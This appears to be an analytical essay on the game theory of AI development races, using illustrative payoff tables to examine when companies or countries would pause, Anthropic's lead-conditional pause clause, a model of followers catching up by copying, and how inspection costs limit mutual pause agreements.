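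Suppose two companies can each launch a powerful system now or in a year. Launching now has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a year of safety work reduces this to 5%. The chance is the same whether one company launches or both do. The first to launch earns 100 and the second earns 20. If they launch together, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 60. If there is a catastrophe, neither company earns anything and each loses 300, whoever was responsible.

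A company without a rival would wait, because waiting is worth 80 and launching now is worth 20. With a rival, its expected results are:

| | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 42 | −44 |
| Company launches now | 20 | −12 |

If the company expects its rival to launch, it should launch too. Each then expects to lose 12, although each could have gained 42 if both had waited.

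The size of the catastrophe does not change this reply. If the rival launches, both companies face the 20% risk whether or not the other company launches too, so a larger loss lowers both figures in the last column by the same amount. With a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, waiting would be worth −584 and launching −552, so launching would still be better by 32. Even a very high estimate of the loss is therefore not enough to stop a company that is sure its rival will go ahead.

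The shared catastrophe matters if the rival is willing to wait, because the company would then create the risk itself by launching. At a loss of 300, waiting is better than launching by 22. If the loss were below about 153, the company would launch even against a rival that was certain to wait. Above that level, joint waiting is stable if each company trusts the other to wait. At a loss of 300, the company should wait if it puts the chance of the rival launching below 41%, and at 3,000, if it puts that chance below 93%.

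But each company acts on its own estimate of the risk. A company that believes the chance of catastrophe is only 2% if it launches now and 0.5% if it launches in a year would launch now even if it knew its rival would wait. Its rival, foreseeing this, should launch as well, so the most optimistic company can determine when everyone launches.

If the two companies agreed to share their earnings equally, neither would gain anything by launching first, so neither would need to fear that its rival would. Liability would also work if a company that launched now had to pay more than 160, on top of the shared loss, when a catastrophe followed. But a company ruined by the catastrophe could not pay, so regulators would have to collect the money or require insurance beforehand.

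### Pausing only with a lead

In the example, waiting is valuable again if a company has a lead. A company a year ahead of its rival can wait the whole year and still launch first, for an expected value of 80. If the risk halves every six months, a company six months ahead can wait until the risk has fallen to 10%, for an expected value of 60.

A clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, links any broader pause to the company's lead. The table gives the reason for such a condition, because a company that pauses while an equally advanced rival launches ends up 32 worse off than if it had joined the race, and the danger stays the same. The example leaves out that a careful company that drops out also loses the chance to influence how others build these systems.

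The clause commits a company to pause only when it is ahead, which can leave every company worse off. When the leading companies are close together, each can truthfully say that its lead is too small, so none of them pauses, even though all would be better off waiting together. A promise to pause if the others do would allow them to wait together. Each company also estimates its own lead, and it has the most reason to find the lead too small when a pause would be most expensive. Outside evaluators could make that estimate instead.

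The 2026 halts were short enough that a lead of a few months could protect the companies, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if safety required a year-long halt.

### When the leading country pauses alone

A leader can usually pause for longer than its lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that is six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts, and the follower had been keeping pace until then, its catch-up time divided by the original lead is roughly

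(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The forecasters estimate that catching up takes 12 months, twice the six-month lead, which gives a u of about 3.9. Copying would then account for about 80% of the follower's progress. If the lead were eight months, the share would be only 58%, so this result depends heavily on figures that nobody has measured well.

Halving the rate of copying, for instance through better security, would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 to almost 15 months. The leader could then pause for longer without losing its place, and in Gan's scenario the global risk after the longest such pause would fall from 29% to 18%.

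These figures assume that the first country to reach the final milestone also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its system defensively. If the follower instead continues until it reaches the same milestone, the results look very different:

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if both continue |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
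| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk cap | 97% | 99% |

A pause by the leader alone is very valuable in one column and almost useless in the other. Supporters and opponents of a national pause may therefore disagree more about whether a leader that finishes first could protect everyone from a careless follower than about how dangerous AI is.

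The rules in the bottom two rows seem to work if the follower is ignored. The risk cap lowers the risk from the leader's own program from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. But in this scenario both rules delay the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up and runs a system just as capable without the same precautions. Its contribution to the global risk rises from 13% in a race to 47% under the cap. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period and do much better. The forecasters preferred the cap because it slows development late, so a national government would need to know how close its rival is before following their advice.

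### Why an agreement to pause may run out

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, and both can do safety research. Assuming the first arrival ends the danger, a mutual pause lowers the global risk to 7% if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3% if it lasts 36. Each country may still be tempted to continue in secret.

Gan uses illustrative payoffs to show the temptation to cheat on a pause. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race.

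Inspections work if they find a secret program soon enough for the other country to restart its own, which returns both to the race. Let q be the chance of a timely discovery. The expected payoff from cheating is then 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q, and honesty is at least as good when q is 32% or more. At 32%, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that cares more about safety than about incentives would want stricter inspections.

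The inspectors must make the discovery before the cheat catches up with the frozen leader, and that time shrinks during the pause. Computing power keeps growing while both countries wait, so a secret program that starts later runs faster, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Shorter notice requires more intensive inspection, which costs more:

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up in secret | Cost of enough inspection to each country | Gain from cooperating before that cost |
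|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9, inspection costs more than cooperation is worth, and the agreement fails even if both countries have kept their word. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to month 31.8. If inspection costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If a country needs two months to restart its work after a discovery, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

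Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection, so these dates are examples, not forecasts. When he used the risks from his own scenario instead of the milder ones behind the payoffs, a race at the start of the pause carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, so a country that discovered cheating would prefer to keep waiting. Its threat to restart would not be believable, and inspections could not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race is less deadly and the threat becomes believable, so the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

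The closer the rivals, the less time there is to respond. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. Competing companies in one country may resemble this case more than the United States and China do, though their government can inspect them far more easily than a foreign power can.

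An agreement can last longer if both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors check that too, because cooperation becomes safer and more valuable. In the example, it then lasts until month 25.5, still well short of the five-year pause (2035 to 2040) in the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement. Inspections would have to become faster or cheaper over the course of a pause that long. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret program would be quick enough at the start, but a program that began in month 12 would catch up in under nine months.
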